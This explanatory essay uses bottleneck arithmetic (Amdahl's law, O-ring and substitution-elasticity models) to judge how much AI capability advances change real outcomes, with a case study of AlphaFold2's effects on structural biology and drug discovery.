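# How to judge whether an AI capability advance matters when you do not know the bottlenecks of the field it affects

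## What is a bottleneck, and why does it decide whether an advance matters?

A bottleneck is the step or input that currently limits what a process produces. Easing it improves the result, while easing any other step does little. The idea comes from factory management. It matters for AI because developers mostly announce abilities, such as finding flaws in software, designing a protein, or solving a class of mathematics problem. Most readers care about later results, such as whether patients recover or whether criminals can still break into a hospital's records. People who had no part in the announcement carry out most of the steps between the ability and those results.

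An AI system makes a *capability advance* when it becomes able to perform a task that it could not perform before, or to perform one much better or more cheaply. An *outcome* is the result in the world by which we judge whether the advance matters, such as approved medicines, repaired software or deaths. A chain of steps connects the advance to the outcome. A *downstream step* comes later in the chain and uses what earlier steps produce.

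Software security is a simple example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For this to reduce break-ins, people still have to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else, and get the software's owners to install it. The 77% figure doesn't measure how fast any of those steps happen.

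Readers can misjudge an advance by treating the new ability as if it were already the outcome, which leads to alarm (or, when the news is good, to what is usually called hype). They can also dismiss it by assuming that some downstream obstacle will keep the outcome where it is. Bengio and colleagues describe both mistakes as pitfalls for policymakers, who may underestimate fast-emerging abilities or overreact to technical advances that never translate into practical use. They trace the difficulty to gaps in the evidence. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a given ability will arrive, and they poorly understand how test scores relate to performance in real settings, so even a perfect forecast of the scores would leave the consequences uncertain.

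The same review gives evidence against both alarm and dismissal. A score of 90% on a programming test does not show that a model can build working software. Yet several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed. Neither alarm nor dismissal is therefore a safe default, and someone who chooses either without knowing which step limits the outcome is guessing.

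### A worked example

Suppose every item in a process must pass through three steps. The first step can handle 100 items an hour, the second 20 and the third 60. The second step is the bottleneck because it limits the process to 20 items an hour. The other two steps have spare capacity, or *slack*, of 80 items an hour at the first and 40 at the third.

| Change | First step | Second step | Third step | Finished items an hour |
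|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Tenfold gain at the first step | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Threefold gain at the second step | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tenfold gain at the second step | 100 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Second and third steps both raised to 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A tenfold gain at the first step only enlarges the pile waiting at the second. Raising the second step to 60 triples output. After that, the second and third steps limit output together, so a further gain at only one of them does not increase output. A tenfold gain at the second step therefore does no better than a threefold one.

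Phetmanee (2026), in *Constraint Migration*, proves the general rule for a model of cybersecurity work in which output equals the smallest capacity in the chain. If AI never makes a step slower, output rises when every step tied for the lowest capacity improves, and otherwise stays the same. Phetmanee also proves that when AI cannot speed up certain steps, for instance because a person must make the decision, output can never exceed the smallest capacity among those steps. If the third step in the example were a human sign-off at 60 an hour, unlimited progress at the other two could at most triple output. An outsider could set that limit of 60 an hour from the sign-off's capacity alone, without knowing anything about the first two steps.

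The model assumes steady rates and no queues, whereas real steps break down and catch up. Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner (2007), in *The evolution of a management philosophy*, point out that a machine with spare capacity can make up for its own stoppages before they upset the schedule, so adding spare capacity is sometimes useful. Output per hour is also not the only measure that matters. A patient waiting for a single result cares about elapsed time, and speeding up any step reduces that by an amount that depends on the step's share of the total. With the assumed figures in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, a twentyfold speedup in a stage that took a fifth of the time makes the whole job about 1.24 times as fast.

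An advance at a step with slack can still matter a lot if it improves the quality of the items passed on, rather than just their number. Phetmanee considers security alerts, some of them false, that analysts must investigate. If the false share stays constant, extra alerts beyond the analysts' capacity do not change the number of real threats found. That number falls only if the alerts become less accurate as their volume grows. Improving quality, by contrast, can raise output. Suppose that the second step in the example inspects 20 items an hour and half are worthless, so 10 good ones go forward. If an AI system at the first step cut the worthless share to a quarter, 15 good ones would go forward, even though the inspectors worked no faster.

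### What one more unit of capacity is worth

The *shadow price* of a constraint is the extra output that one more unit of capacity would bring. At the start of the example, the second step has a shadow price of one, since a capacity of 21 would give an output of 21. The first and third steps have a shadow price of zero.

The term belongs to linear programming, a branch of mathematics for finding the best plan under fixed limits. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) gives an example with two products, A and B, worth 3 and 5 a unit. At most 4 units of A can be made. There are 12 units of one resource, and each unit of B uses 2 of them. There are 18 units of a second resource, and each unit of A uses 3 of them and each unit of B uses 2. The best plan makes 2 units of A and 6 of B, for a value of 36. Raising the limit on A from 4 to 5 leaves the value at 36, because the best plan makes only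 2 units of A. An extra unit of the first resource raises the value to 37.5, and an extra unit of the second raises it to 37.

In that case both resources run out at once, yet more of either one helps, because the planner can change the mix of products to make partial use of the extra. The three-step chain allows no such adjustment. With the second and third steps tied at 60, one more unit at only one of them adds nothing to output. Real fields fall somewhere between these two cases. When people argue about whether a bottleneck will hold, they are often disagreeing about what economists call *substitutability*, which is how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

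A shadow price also holds only while the change in capacity stays within a certain range, as the lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis 2* note. In the example, the second step's shadow price is one until its capacity reaches 60, and then it drops to zero. A shadow price describes the effect of a small addition, but an AI advance may multiply a capacity by ten. An insider may therefore be correct that "we would pay anything for one more of these", but that tells us little about the value of a thousand more.

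In management, the same logic appears in the *theory of constraints*, which the physicist Eliyahu Goldratt developed after a neighbour asked for help with scheduling at a chicken-coop plant. According to Watson and colleagues, Goldratt's program tripled the plant's output within a short time. Blackstone's *Theory of constraints* (2001) uses Goldratt's definition of a constraint as "anything that limits the performance of a system relative to its goal". Two of Goldratt's rules are that an hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost for the whole system, and that an hour saved at a non-bottleneck "is just a mirage".

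The theory has a five-step procedure. Managers identify the constraint, get the most out of it as it stands, and run everything else at its pace. If they still need more output, they add capacity at the constraint. Then they start again, since the constraint may now lie elsewhere. New technology usually enters at the fourth step, after managers have found the constraint and got what they could from its existing capacity. AI developers often announce a new ability without having done either for the field it affects.

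Watson and colleagues cite studies in which plants run this way produced more, with less inventory, than plants using rival methods. They also report that under 5% of American manufacturing plants relied on the theory to drive their improvement efforts in 2003. The studies looked at factories, where a manager can often see unfinished parts piled up in front of the slow machine. Queues in medicine, law and scientific research are much harder to see.

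### One field, several bottlenecks

Watson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint, which are physical limits, weak demand, and policies, meaning formal or informal rules that hold output down. For judging AI, it helps to divide bottlenecks slightly more finely, into physical, informational, financial, legal and social ones.

Bengio and colleagues give examples of each in their account of AI. A chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. Outside auditors struggle to assess the safety of models because developers disclose little about their training data, and few independent researchers could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to repeat the training. Weapons treaties and national security laws restrict the experiments that would show how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment,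 so reliable counts are scarce. The distinction matters because a better model may do nothing about a treaty or a victim's embarrassment, while changing a rule can speed up a step that no model could.

Goldratt's definition ends with "relative to its goal", so a field has no bottleneck until someone specifies an outcome. If the aim is a longer list of known software flaws, the limiting step may be the search for them. But the people who write and test repairs may be the limit when the aim is repaired software, and a faster search would then only lengthen their queue.

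The bottleneck also depends on who is acting. Attackers who find a flaw can use it without anyone's approval. Bengio and colleagues observe that defenders hesitate to adopt AI security tools partly because there are no standard methods for checking the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not face. The same ability can therefore speed up one side but not the other. In Phetmanee's model, the ratio of attackers' output to defenders' output rises exactly when the attackers gain proportionately more. If a new tool doubles the speed of a search that was limiting the attackers, while the defenders are waiting on manual approval, the ratio doubles even though both sides have the tool.

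One study in Bengio and colleagues' review found that OpenAI's o3 model was better at troubleshooting laboratory protocols than 94% of experts trained in virology. Failed protocols may well be the bottleneck for a trained team with a working laboratory, but a novice without equipment or access to regulated materials would need to get those first. Specialists still disagree about whether harmful AI abilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or bring novices within reach of a weapon, and much of that dispute is about which step limits each group.

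### Why outsiders seldom know the bottleneck

People rarely write down what a field's bottleneck is. Bengio and colleagues list the shortage of data on real-world constraints among the main gaps in forecasting AI progress, so even AI specialists lack this knowledge about their own field. An outsider is unlikely to know more about what constrains clinical trials or building permits. Existing records can also mislead. According to Watson and colleagues, most American plants in the early 1980s measured workers by individual efficiency, so workers sometimes ignored the schedule and made parts for stock to look busy. Efficiency figures could therefore be high at stations that were adding nothing to the plant's output.

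Bottlenecks also move. Phetmanee calls a change in the set of slowest steps "constraint migration", and in the example above a single improvement is enough to cause it. An account of what limits a field may have been accurate two years ago but wrong today, especially if AI has since eased that step, or if engineers and investors worked on it because it was lagging. Historians of technology call such a lagging part a "reverse salient".

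When developers announce an advance, they report measurements of the step they improved. They seldom have figures for later steps, where much of the remaining work may be. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent wrote code that functioned, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The code would have passed a test that checked only whether it worked. An announcement can therefore mislead readers about the outcome without being false or exaggerated. For example, two developers could each truthfully announce a tenfold gain, one at the first step of the three-step process and the other at the second. The first gain would leave output at 20 items an hour, while the second would raise it to 60.

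## How much can improving one step change the whole?

Even a reader who knows little about a field can use simple arithmetic to set an upper limit on what an advance will do. The calculation depends on how the steps combine. For example, the times that successive steps take are added, while the chances of getting through each step are multiplied.

### When each step takes time

Computer designers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it speeds up. Let p be the share of the total time that a step takes, and s the factor by which that step speeds up. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

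S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes a 30-day step ten times faster. That step now takes 3 days and the rest still takes 70, so the project takes 73 days and is 1.37 times faster. If the step took no time at all, the project would be only three days shorter still, or 1.43 times faster than it was originally.

| Share of total time (p) | Step twice as fast | Step ten times as fast | Step instantaneous |
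|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The last column is the ceiling, 1/(1 − p), which does not depend on how good the AI is. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which models the human effort that AI-assisted work still needs, Liang (2026) calls the law "ultimately just algebra" but credits it with shaping decades of processor design.

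An advance often speeds up several steps by different amounts. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the law to that case. Dividing each step's original share of the time by its speed-up and adding the results gives the new time as a fraction of the old. One divided by that fraction is the overall speed-up. If AI makes a step that takes 30% of the time ten times faster and one that takes 20% twice as fast, and leaves the remaining half alone, the new time is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.63 of the old, so the job is 1.59 times faster. Averaging the three speed-ups, weighted by each one's share of the original time, would wrongly give 3.9.

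Amdahl's law assumes that the arrangement of the steps stays the same, so it does not account for gains from rearranging them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gain from a trial in a South Korean factory, where an AI-controlled robot took over the soldering on an electric-motor line. Previously, one operator had run a dipping machine, soldered the cables and inspected the motors in turn, which took about 319 seconds per motor, 51% of it spent on soldering. The robot took an average of 159 seconds to solder, compared with 141 for experienced workers, so the law would predict no gain. But the operator could now do the other two jobs while the robot soldered. Kim and colleagues estimate that this raised the stage's throughput by 81–99%, but that of the whole production process by only about 5%. That small overall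 gain fits the law's broader implication that a large improvement to one part of a process may do little for the whole.

### When items can fail

In many fields, most candidates fail before the end of the process. Suppose 1,000 candidates enter a process with three stages, which pass 60%, 30% and 50% of those that reach them. Multiplying the rates gives 9%, so 90 candidates succeed. If AI raises the middle rate from 30% to 40%, 120 succeed, which is a third more. The increase would still be a third if the other two rates were different.

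Perfecting a stage that passes a share q of its candidates multiplies successes by at most 1/q. A stage that already passes 90% can add no more than about 11%, while one that passes 30% could more than triple the total. This assumes that the other stages' pass rates don't change. If the middle stage passed more candidates only by becoming more lenient, the last stage's pass rate might fall from 50% to 37.5%, which would bring the total back to 90 successes.

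Which step improves also affects the cost of each success. Suppose an early test costs $10 per candidate, a later one costs $90, and each passes half. A hundred entrants then yield 25 successes at $220 each. Raising either pass rate to 100% doubles the successes to 50. Each success costs $200 if the early pass rate improves, because all 100 candidates go on to the expensive test, but only $110 if the later one does. A late failure wastes everything spent up to that point, which is one reason drug developers care so much about failures in late trials.

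Small gains at many steps can add up to more than a large gain at one. Liang calculates that a job of 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds 36.6% of the time. At 95% reliability per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. Raising every step from 95% to 99% therefore makes success about sixty times as likely, while perfecting one step and leaving the rest at 95% makes it about 5% more likely.

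### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer extended this multiplication from success rates to quality in general. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named the model after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although thousands of other components had worked. Each worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's full value that we can expect to survive that worker's task. A q of 0.95 may mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Expected output is

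E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, each done by one worker, k is the amount of capital, and the exponent α sets how much extra capital helps. B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. Because the qualities multiply, ten tasks done at quality 0.95 yield 60% of the full value, and ten at 0.99 yield 90%. In this model, quantity can't make up for quality, so in Kremer's example a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

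The value of improving one task depends on how well people do the others. Suppose AI raises one of ten tasks from 0.9 to 1. If the other nine are at 0.99, the improvement adds 9% of the product's full value. If they are at 0.8, it adds 1.3%. A tool that perfects a single task is therefore worth most to a team that already does everything else well, which bears on the dispute over whether AI mainly helps experts or novices. A tool that improves every task can help a weak team more, because that team has more room to improve. Raising all ten tasks from 0.8 to 0.9 takes the product from 11% to 35% of its full value.

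In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that a worker who hands one task to a machine can use the freed time to do the remaining tasks better. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating others, and the firm may have to automate several at once to benefit. They conclude that adding up AI's effects task by task gives the wrong total. The common indices of how exposed jobs are to AI add up effects this way, and so overstate how many workers AI will displace.

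### When one input can partly replace another

A laboratory with too few technicians might run more computer simulations and choose its experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as in the three-step process described earlier. Higher values mean substitution is easier.

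The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function. With two equally weighted inputs, A and B, output is

Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When A and B both equal 1, output is 1. If AI then makes A unlimited, the limit on output depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so A^r is 1/A, which shrinks to zero and leaves only the ½ from B. Raising ½ to the power −1 gives 2, so output can at most double. At an elasticity of 0.8, r is −0.25. The A term again shrinks to zero, but the outer exponent is now −4. Raising ½ to the power −4 gives 16, so output can grow to at most 16 times its starting level.

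| Elasticity (σ) | A rises tenfold | A rises a thousandfold | A unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 8.31 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | no limit |

So two people can agree that B is the bottleneck and that AI will make A practically unlimited, and still disagree eightfold about the result. They may not notice this while the advance is modest, because a tenfold rise in A gives 1.82 on one view and 2.69 on the other. Experience with moderate improvements therefore does little to settle what an extreme one would do.

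### Benjamin Jones on AI in research

Benjamin Jones (2025) uses this kind of formula in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* to estimate how much AI could speed up a field of research on a fixed budget. In the model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. An elasticity, set at 0.5 in the main examples, represents the strength of these bottlenecks. The examples also assume that a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, roughly in line with American and OECD statistics.

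If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5, because it doesn't account for a laboratory spending what it no longer has to pay for machine work on people. That increases spending on people by a factor of 1.5, which multiplies the first 1.5 to give 2.25. However, AI cannot replace a telescope or a building. If it performs only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks would make research progress just 44% faster.

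Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks speeds up progress at most fourfold, while automating 90% speeds it up as much as 225-fold. Benjamin Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster. In the model, machines can't achieve this at any level of productivity until they take over about half of the human tasks. If they take over 60%, they need to be about 100 times as productive as machines are at the start, and if they take over 80%, about ten times. Once AI is good at some tasks, extending it to other tasks matters more than improving it further at the same ones.

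An earlier study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. It compared teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also suggests asking whether a field's progress sped up dramatically when one of its important tasks became vastly easier. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but our understanding of economies has not improved nearly as much.

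An advance can matter even if its ceiling is low. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

### Charles Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to whole economies. In this work a *weak link* is a task that limits output because plenty of everything else cannot make up for it. An earlier paper by Charles Jones, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, used the idea to help explain how incomes could differ 50-fold between countries. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, now ask how much GDP would rise if AI made some set of tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

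(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 6% at 0.75. The elasticity matters far more when the share is large. Jones and Tonetti assume, for illustration, that half of all labour, worth a third of GDP, is thinking work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its former level at 0.75.

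The two economists prefer an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Published estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that. The history of computing also supports a low elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Charles Jones's argument, notes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while American growth has stayed near 2% a year. The share of business income that goes to computers has also fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When an input becomes much cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their money on it, the elasticity is probably below one.

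Jones and Tonetti's calculations suggest that past growth came mainly from giving machines new tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving as they did, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each decade, and it falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1.

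Their forecasts vary even more. In their preliminary March 2026 draft, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above trend if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, puts growth at 30% or more by 2040 because its author expects automation to come sooner. Agreeing that weak links exist therefore resolves little of the disagreement about growth.

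Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the gains from AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. In the two-input formula with an elasticity of 0.5, increasing one input tenfold multiplies output by only 1.8, but dividing it by ten cuts output to less than a fifth of its original level. An attacker who disables a payment system needs to overcome only the steps that protect it, while making the economy richer requires improving nearly everything.

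### What the formulas hold fixed

All of these calculations describe a process as people currently organise it. Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. Liang contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which assumes people use extra speed to do more work in the same time. If AI makes that 30-day step ten times faster, the team may spend the same 30 days testing ten times as many designs. The project still takes 100 days, so Amdahl's law shows no gain, although the chosen design may be much better. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that even in computing, a fixed split between the parts that can and cannot speed up no longer describes modern hardware.

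People may also rearrange the steps. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model AI as carrying out runs of neighbouring steps without a person in between. It can then make sense to give AI a step that people do better, to keep the run unbroken. Two jobs with the same number of steps suited to AI can gain very different amounts, depending on whether those steps are next to each other. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) concludes that better AI may have little effect until it is good enough for firms to reorganise around it, and that the effect may then be large. A series of disappointing results is therefore weak evidence about the next improvement.

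*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects to the weak-link forecasts because new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in a general way, whereas inventors have strong reasons to concentrate on bottlenecks. It also doubts that relationships fitted to the past 40 years will hold if AI changes how people do research. The essay gives reasons to widen the range of the forecasts, but it offers no rival model with its own numbers to show by how much.

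The formulas can also overestimate the gain. A faster step can make the whole worse, and none of the formulas allows for this. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes how AI can generate more candidate chip designs than engineers and their testing tools can check, which reduces the number of designs they accept. Benjamin Jones notes that new research tools may create new tasks for people, which offsets some of the automation.

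### What an outsider can estimate

The share of time a step takes is usually the easiest input to bound, because finished projects have recorded dates. If a step takes between 20% and 40% of the total time, the maximum speedup of the whole process is between 1.25 and 1.67 times, however fast the developer claims the step can become, as long as the process keeps its present form. Pass rates are almost as easy to bound in fields that publish how many candidates enter and leave each stage.

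To use the economic formulas, an outsider should look for shares of spending. Jones and Tonetti use these because payments are recorded in accounts, while the share of tasks that AI could perform is hard to observe. Measuring AI's productivity at each task takes expertise, and the results soon go out of date. An outsider can avoid these measurements by assuming that AI's productivity is infinite and calculating the largest possible overall gain.

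The elasticity is the hardest number to estimate. It is probably no higher than one if a mistake in any one task ruins the result, or if the share of spending on an input falls when that input becomes cheaper. Neither sign is precise enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.8, so it is safer to calculate with both. For tasks that make up 2% of spending, Jones and Tonetti's formula then gives a ceiling between 1.02 and 1.08, so the uncertainty hardly matters. For tasks that make up a third of spending, the ceiling ranges from 1.5 to 5.1.

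## What did AI change in drug discovery, and what did it leave unchanged?

We can check this arithmetic against events in drug discovery. In 2021 an AI system made one early step, finding a protein's shape, almost free, and economists have since measured what happened at the steps around it.

Most medicines are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, divide the path to such a medicine into four steps. Biologists first establish that a protein plays a part in a disease. Chemists then search for molecules that bind to it and adjust the promising ones. Next, researchers test the drug, mostly in animals, to learn how the body absorbs and breaks it down and whether it does harm. Trials in people come last. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in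 patients, and phase 3 tests it on larger numbers before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Saquinavir, the first of a family of HIV drugs, followed these steps. Researchers showed that the virus could not replicate without a certain enzyme, structural biologists published the enzyme's shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to block it. American regulators approved the drug in 1995. This took about six years instead of the usual 10 to 15 because regulators had sped up their reviews in response to the AIDS emergency.

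*Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, a review of cancer-drug development, gives typical durations of 4.5 years for discovery, one for preclinical testing, 6.5 for the three trial phases together, and 1.5 from submission to launch, for a total of 13.5 years. If discovery took no time, medicines would arrive 1.5 times as fast. Fiona Marshall, the head of biomedical research at Novartis, suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI could eventually save five years of discovery but could not bypass safety trials in people. Saving five years would reduce the 13.5-year total to 8.5.

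### What happened after AlphaFold2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the chain. In a blind prediction contest held every two years, the winning entries through 2016 rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, and the assessors had long considered a score of 90 equal to an experimental result. DeepMind released 365,000 predictions free online in July 2021, and a year later the collection covered more than 200 million proteins.

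Hill and Stein first looked at structural biologists, the people whose work AlphaFold2 seemed most likely to replace. Journals require these biologists to deposit the molecular structures they find in a public archive. After removing near-duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus, Hill and Stein counted 61,638 deposits between 2017 and early 2024. The rate hardly changed after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so the biologists were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing such work at about the same rate.

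One explanation is that tenured specialists keep doing the work they know, even if it is no longer needed. Another is that a prediction doesn't fully replace an experiment. Earlier work that Hill and Stein cite found that AlphaFold2 misplaced about 10% of the amino acids whose positions it had predicted with very high confidence. The model also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a chemist may need to know its shape with a particular drug attached.

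Biologists used the predictions as a starting point for their own experiments. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and infer its structure from the resulting pattern. This is much easier with a similar, known structure as a template. Among proteins with no known relative, just under half of such experiments used a template before the release, and that share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By the end of the period, more than half of the template-based structures without a close relative were solved with an AlphaFold template. AlphaFold2 therefore made a step in the experimenters' work easier without reducing the amount of work they did.

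### Research on newly mapped proteins

To measure the effect on other fields, Hill and Stein compared proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that did not. They used a curated database of about 570,000 biologically important proteins, only 8% of which had a structure. The predictions gave biologists new information mainly about the other 92%. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, work on those proteins should have grown faster than work on the 8% once the predictions appeared.

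Proteins with a structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers each to begin with, depending on how one counts a paper about several proteins, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. They left out papers that reported structures, to measure only the research that might build on them. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates from 2017 to 2020. Afterwards, research on the newly mapped proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the others, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. Hill and Stein summarise the range as 15 to 40%.

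A case from fertility research shows how a predicted structure can help. Biochemist Andrea Pauli's lab knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein with no solved structure and no known role in reproduction. The team proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise the egg protein, and tested this experimentally.

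Two checks make it less likely that some other event in 2021 caused the shift. By 2024, papers on newly mapped proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on the other group did. Hill and Stein also compared short proteins on either side of a cutoff, because DeepMind made no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids. Among those without an experimental structure, research grew much more on proteins just long enough to receive a prediction, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how large the effect was.

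The result is relative, so some of the rise may be research that moved away from well-known proteins. Newly mapped proteins accounted for about 44% of this research before 2021, when a paper on several proteins is counted as a fraction of a paper for each. By the same count, the estimated rise is 22%, which would mean about 10% more research overall if all of it was additional. That is a modest total gain, but a large effect for one tool to have on a whole field of biology within three years.

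### No detectable rise in early drug work

Hill and Stein then repeated the comparison for the second step toward a medicine, using a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules act on a protein. They found no detectable increase for the newly mapped proteins.

The study's estimate is a rise of about 2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a third. It therefore can't rule out an increase as large as the average one in basic research. The data are noisy because chemists concentrate on very few proteins. Only 1% of the proteins in the sample had any recorded drug experiment between 2017 and 2024, and before AlphaFold2, proteins with a known structure averaged about 60 times as much activity as those without. The data also cover only three years after AlphaFold2's release. Drug companies do much of this work in-house and never publish it,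 so a company could have started work on a newly mapped protein in 2022 without it appearing in the database. The study is good evidence against a large increase in published drug work on the newly mapped proteins, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

### Why AlphaFold's users appear to gain more

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy, reports larger effects. It analysed 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biology. Their work, and papers linked to AlphaFold2, were 22.6 to 34.2% more likely to be cited in a patent. However, researchers published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more.

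These figures can be accurate even though the total number of structures barely changed. Hill and Stein counted the whole field's output, while Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared adopters of the tool with non-adopters. If a tenth of a field adopts a tool and each adopter produces 45% more, the field's output rises by 4.5%, which is easy to miss in quarterly counts.

Researchers who adopted AlphaFold2 may also have already differed from those who didn't. Hill and Stein cite a study which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson try to correct for this by matching researchers on their earlier records and checking that their careers had been developing similarly. But two researchers with the same record can have different plans, and one who is about to start on an unfamiliar protein has more reason to use a predicted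 structure. Some of the 45 to 49% may therefore come from differences between the researchers rather than from AlphaFold2.

Hill and Stein's method has the opposite weakness. If AlphaFold2 helped work on both groups of proteins equally, for example by making them easier to compare, the difference between the groups would not change and the method would miss the benefit. The two studies also measure applied work differently. A patent that cites a paper may concern a protein whose structure biologists solved decades ago, and a citation does not show that anyone ran a drug experiment. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but the researchers who used it saw no such increase across all their work. Hill and Stein's counts are therefore better evidence of how far AlphaFold2 has changed drug discovery, while the users' gains suggest where changes might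 appear later.

### Where the bottleneck seems to lie

Hill and Stein think drug researchers have shown no clear response probably because a protein's structure alone isn't enough to start a drug project. Chemists also need good evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. The newly mapped proteins had received little of this work, but research on their role in disease has increased sharply since 2023, so drug projects may follow. Hill and Stein doubt the other explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. A US National Institutes of Health programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

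On this reading, the missing structures were a bottleneck for basic research on neglected proteins, while something else limited drug discovery. The field's longer history also suggests this. Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the labour needed to work out a protein's structure from X-ray data had already fallen at least a thousandfold over about 50 years. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules each chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. People in the industry call this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

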